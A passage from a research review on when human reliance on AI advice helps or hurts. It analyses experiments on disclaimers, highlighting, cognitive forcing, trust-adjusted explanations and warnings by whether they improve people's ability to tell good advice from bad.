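Each piece of evidence is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The weight *β* is the person's trust in the AI, and a *β* of 1 means they don't discount its evidence. The formula describes someone who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new. If the driver and the route planner both used the same traffic report, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and a driver who ignores this counts the report twice.

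Let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who ignores the overlap, advice from a weak enough AI lowers accuracy below what they would achieve alone when:

*λ* > 1 − *β*/2

At full trust, this requires an overlap of more than half. Lower trust raises the threshold, so some distrust protects people from an AI that mostly repeats what they already know. Above the threshold, a somewhat stronger AI can do more harm than a very weak one, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

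The workers were far from that danger. Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved, which puts the threshold at an overlap of about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the workers seem to have allowed for some of it, which reduces the risk further. In this experiment, the stronger AI made people more accurate, and the main problem was that they used it too little.

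Trials have also found that doctors with an AI's help do not always outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three such trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that an AI's opinion improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own, but again the doctors did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

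People who know a subject well can still add a lot when they work with AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions where teams could consult an AI, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two systems and then gave a final answer. Players and AI together did better than either did alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither side had started with.

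Even these players lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed correct suggestions in 3.9% of cases and were misled by wrong ones in 1.7%. Agreement from an AI system contributed to the misses. When one of the two systems backed the players' wrong answer, they missed the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. However, the setting favoured teamwork, because the question writers had tried to write questions that would expose different weaknesses in people and AI. The systems were also only 30–80% accurate, which left the players plenty of errors to correct.

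A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, and people may stop looking for them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Reading less carefully can be sensible if the AI is rarely wrong, but here it lowered the recruiters' performance more than the better advice raised it.

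Rare AI errors can still have a severe effect on the cases where they occur. The same paper cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. If an AI made such an error on one scan in a hundred, a drop of that size would lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point, even though some of the affected patients might have a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have found.

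People can review only the cases on which the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 such questions, 76 of which a language model got wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them more accurate on the 46 questions it got right but gave no meaningful improvement on the 76 it got wrong, where their help was most needed.

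## Which interventions improve discernment and which only change the amount of reliance

Interventions that make people warier of AI advice tend to reduce over-reliance, because people then follow less of the advice, whether it is wrong or right. An intervention improves discernment if people accept less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. An intervention that doesn't improve discernment can still help people who too often overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are.

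### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in a preregistered experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test, which require no legal knowledge, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good advice with bad. Both tasks were hard. Before seeing the advice, people got 36% of the logic questions right, where guessing would score 20%, and their estimates were off by 46% on average.

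A control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice plus a sentence reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group's advice left out the answer, so people had to infer it from the argument or finish the calculation themselves.

| | Logic: helpful advice rejected | Logic: unhelpful advice followed | Jars: helpful advice rejected | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
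|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 34% | 56% | 9% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 9% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 48% | 38% | 7% | 77% |
| Answer left out | 42% | 37% | 33% | 57% |

For the jars, the table counts any movement towards the advice as following it.

On the logic questions, all three interventions led people to follow unhelpful advice less often, but only the disclaimer did so without making them reject helpful advice more often. Sensitivity (*d*′), which measures how well people distinguished helpful from unhelpful advice, was 0.70 with the disclaimer and 0.26 with plain advice. Highlighting barely changed *d*′ (0.36) and mostly made people more reluctant to switch answers, with *c* rising from −0.28 to 0.13.

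The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. The AI was right and the person's first answer wrong on about 26% of the logic questions, or roughly 50 cases per group, so the five-point fall in rejected advice is only two or three answers. Bo and colleagues rely on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (*p* = 0.04). But this was one of twelve comparisons of the ratio, and they did not correct for multiple tests. The ratio can also rise just because people become more reluctant to accept advice. Someone with the control group's *d*′ who accepted only 20% of helpful advice would have a ratio of about 1.48.

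Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. One reason may be that Bo and colleagues counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. Nearly two thirds of first answers were wrong, so many of the switches that the interventions prevented would not have lowered accuracy.

In the jar task, leaving the final number out of the advice mainly changed how much people relied on it. They followed much less unhelpful advice but also ignored much more helpful advice, and *d*′ hardly changed (0.30 to 0.26). Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were satisfied with their estimate did not think the extra arithmetic was worth the trouble.

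People's confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly relied on themselves or the AI than after they chose correctly between the two.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before or while they see the advice, for example by adding a delay or making them ask for help. The two-stage decision is a mild form of it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs on choices about nutrition. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that study over-relied less with these designs than when explanations appeared from the start. Less over-reliance shows better discernment only if people don't also reject more correct advice. It is also hard to tell how well explanations on request worked,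 because Buçinca and colleagues combined those results with results for other designs.

Kokje and colleagues tested advice on demand. Eighty people judged whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from a model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. For half of the pairs, the model's prediction appeared immediately. For the other half, people could press a key to see it.

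Participants pressed the key for about 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was no different. When the model was right, the odds of a correct answer were 13% lower with advice on demand. When the model was wrong, the odds were about 40% higher, although that difference could have been due to chance. This pattern is consistent with people simply relying on the model less. They asked for advice when they were unsure and then followed it more readily than when it always appeared, so asking did not protect them from the model's errors.

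In another experiment, 86 people judged pairs under three conditions: without help, with the model's prediction always visible, or with the prediction shown only if it contradicted their first answer. Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance and under-reliance were lower when people saw the advice only after a disagreement. But their count of over-reliance leaves out pairs on which the person had already made the same mistake as the model and therefore saw no advice, and including those pairs changes the result.

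| | Prediction always visible | Prediction only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer went against a right prediction | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer matched a wrong prediction | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People agreed with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, so the change was in the amount of reliance rather than discernment. That is a reasonable trade with a model this accurate, and final accuracy was slightly higher, though not significantly so.

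Kokje and colleagues also tested a display of uncertainty, the model's similarity score for the two faces. All 77 participants saw the model's prediction for every pair, with the score either always visible or available on request. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People requested the score for about 13% of pairs and then tended to reject the prediction, even when it was right. They probably asked when they already doubted the model, so the score may not have caused the rejections. Neither this display nor the highlighted words in the logic questions clearly helped people separate good advice from bad.

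### Matching the help to a person's trust

A person who trusts an AI too much may need different help from one who trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this idea with laypeople who answered school science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On their own, the laypeople got 67% right and the doctors 74%. Each participant worked through 30 problems, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

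Those ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tried this first with a simulated AI and then with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which advised two groups of 30 people on the science questions.

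| | Same help throughout | Help adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates when trust was low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row is the most informative. Someone who follows the same share of good and bad advice scores 100% on that sum, whatever that share is, so the lower figure suggests better discernment. One type of error may still have risen, but by less than the other fell. With the simulated AI, adjusted explanations also reduced the sum for both doctors and laypeople. Giving explanations on every problem was less effective, and always giving supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

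It is not obvious why the explanations helped. Srinivasan and Thomason had asked GPT-4o for a convincing case for each option, so wrong answers came with convincing arguments too. Perhaps people could see that some of the arguments were weak. Or they may have taken more time, because they had to wait 15 seconds after seeing a supporting explanation before they could answer. In a separate test on the science questions, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance and the sum of both errors when trust was high, so this form of cognitive forcing seems to have improved discernment. A message that the AI was "thinking", which delayed the advice for people with low trust, had little effect.

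The method would be difficult to use outside an experiment. It requires a trust rating after every decision, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions, their best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with the ratings. People at work also rarely learn the right answer straight away. The comparison in the table has a weakness too. The help may have changed who later reported low or high trust, so the two groups' answers may come from different sorts of people.

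### Two warnings with different results

Warning people takes much less effort than the interventions above, but the results of two recent studies appear to conflict on whether it works. Peters and Scharlau found that telling people to stay sceptical made them perform slightly worse. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that reminding people that an AI can make mistakes made them less likely to accept its biased recommendations.

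The 131 participants in the Paderborn study sorted images first alone and then with AI advice. Those who came to the laboratory did the two rounds at least a day apart. Some participants classified geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then returned to 90%. One group read that the AI was very good, that it might still make some errors and that they should use its classifications. The other group read the same information and were also encouraged to trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

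Vicente and Matute's participants played doctors judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The AI's advice was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, all with the same narrow 60-to-40 majority. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some people read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither statement. In the next two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, one group read that AI can be biased and make mistakes, while another read only that it can reduce human error.

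| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paderborn, neutral instruction | 46% | 14% |
| Paderborn, sceptical instruction | 44% | 15% |
| Tissue samples 1, no figure | 29% | 5% |
| Tissue samples 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| Tissue samples 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Tissue samples 2, no reminder | 30% | 6% |
| Tissue samples 2, reminder | 17% | 6% |
| Tissue samples 3, no reminder | 35% | 3% |
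| Tissue samples 3, reminder | 32% | 5% |

For the tissue samples, the last column covers only samples with an equally narrow majority of the other colour. People made almost no mistakes on the rest.

In the Paderborn study, the sceptical instruction seems to have changed almost nothing, so "worsened" is too strong a word. Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory to measure how well people sorted the images, not how well they judged the advice. With the AI's help, *d*′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group. The clearest difference was on images with right advice, where the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less. On images with wrong advice, the sceptical group lost slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance. The rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice each differed by less than two percentage points between the groups,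 and the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by at least 12 to 1.

In the first two tissue experiments, by contrast, the warnings appear to have improved discernment. People followed much less wrong advice and rejected little or no additional right advice. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those who read nothing, but did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct", so their result is stronger evidence for warning people about errors than for any particular wording.

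Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. One is that even the neutral group in the Paderborn experiment had read that the AI might make errors, while the comparison groups in the tissue experiments had read nothing about errors. The Paderborn experiment therefore compared a stronger warning with a weaker one.

The tissue samples were also much easier to check. In the third experiment, people who classified them without help were wrong on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. In Paderborn, people working without help had a *d*′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. A warned person could expect to find the right answer by looking at a tissue sample again, but a second look at a fake photograph might not help. The AI's mistakes on the tissue samples also followed a pattern that people could learn,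 whereas the AI's errors in Paderborn were random.

The measures differed as well. Vicente and Matute based their main analysis on cases where the AI was wrong, so a warning that also made people reject correct advice would still have looked successful. Their other error rates show that this didn't happen much. Peters and Scharlau analysed cases with correct and incorrect advice, and the drawback they found was in the cases with correct advice.

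These explanations have to be weighed against the third tissue experiment, which repeated the second experiment's reminder on the same task. Over-reliance fell by only 3 points, instead of about 13. The published standard deviations imply that this gap could easily be due to chance, and a real reduction of around 9 points would fit both results. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

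Even a successful warning could leave people worse off than without the AI. In the third experiment, people with the AI's help averaged almost four mistakes on the 60 samples, with or without the reminder, while people who worked alone averaged about two.

Vicente and Matute find a benefit from the reminder after the AI was switched off. On the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong, people who had read the reminder made mistakes 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without the reminder and 6% for those who had never used it. Only the group without the reminder did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. However, a direct test of the reminder would compare the two groups that had used the AI, and they did not differ significantly.

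### Teaching people where a model fails

Teaching people where a model tends to fail could help them decide which answers to doubt, which a general warning cannot do. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used an automated method to find the kinds of question on which a model did badly, then taught people to recognise them. After this training, people classified certain images more accurately with an AI's help, but they did no better on exam questions with GPT-3.5.

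Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons had failed on the exam questions. They found that the model did have weak areas large enough to teach, but that automatic methods were inconsistent at finding and describing them. They also questioned using final accuracy to measure success, since someone may learn not to trust a model with linear equations and still be unable to solve one. In their own user study, teaching improved people's ability to predict whether the model would get a question right, but not their accuracy with its help.

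Discernment requires people to predict a model's errors and to act on the prediction. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 30 questions of one type wrong, just enough for Stringham and colleagues to count the type as worth teaching. A person who follows the rule "do not use the model for these" rejects 20 right answers along with the 10 wrong ones. The rule helps only if they can answer more than 20 of the 30 correctly alone. Everyone else would be better off learning to check those answers carefully, if they can.

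Lessons about a model's weak skills also become less useful as its remaining errors become more spread out. Someone who learned not to rely on GPT-4o for its one weak skill in school mathematics would still encounter most of its errors.

### Do simple and complex tasks need different remedies?

Two experiments, the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues and the biography study by Zhang and colleagues, tested highlighted explanations at several levels of difficulty. The explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard in the maze study, but when it was easy in the biography study.

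Task difficulty alone is therefore not enough to choose a remedy. Both results make sense if explanations help when people can use them to check the answer. Zhang and colleagues analysed only cases with wrong advice, so their result does not show whether people accepted correct advice. The maze result is stronger evidence of discernment because accuracy in hard mazes also rose, which would be unlikely if people had simply rejected more of the AI's suggestions.

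No comparable experiment has varied difficulty for any of the other remedies described here. Bo and colleagues used two hard tasks. Srinivasan and Thomason used science questions and diagnoses, but the participants and the kinds of problem differed between the two, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of difficulty.

People probably need different remedies depending on whether they can check the advice, which is often harder in complex tasks. If they can check it but don't bother, a reminder, a short pause or higher pay for accuracy (which worked in the mazes) may be enough. If they can't check it, asking them to be careful can only make them follow the AI more or less often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. They would benefit more from a way to check the answer, or from knowing whether the AI is usually more accurate than they are.

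The logic questions partly support this reading. They were hard, but a person with enough time could reason through them, and leaving out the AI's answer seems to have made people somewhat better at judging its advice (*d*′ rose from 0.26 to 0.53). It didn't help with the jars, which were also hard. Someone who finished the AI's calculation would know what number it recommended but still couldn't count the beans.
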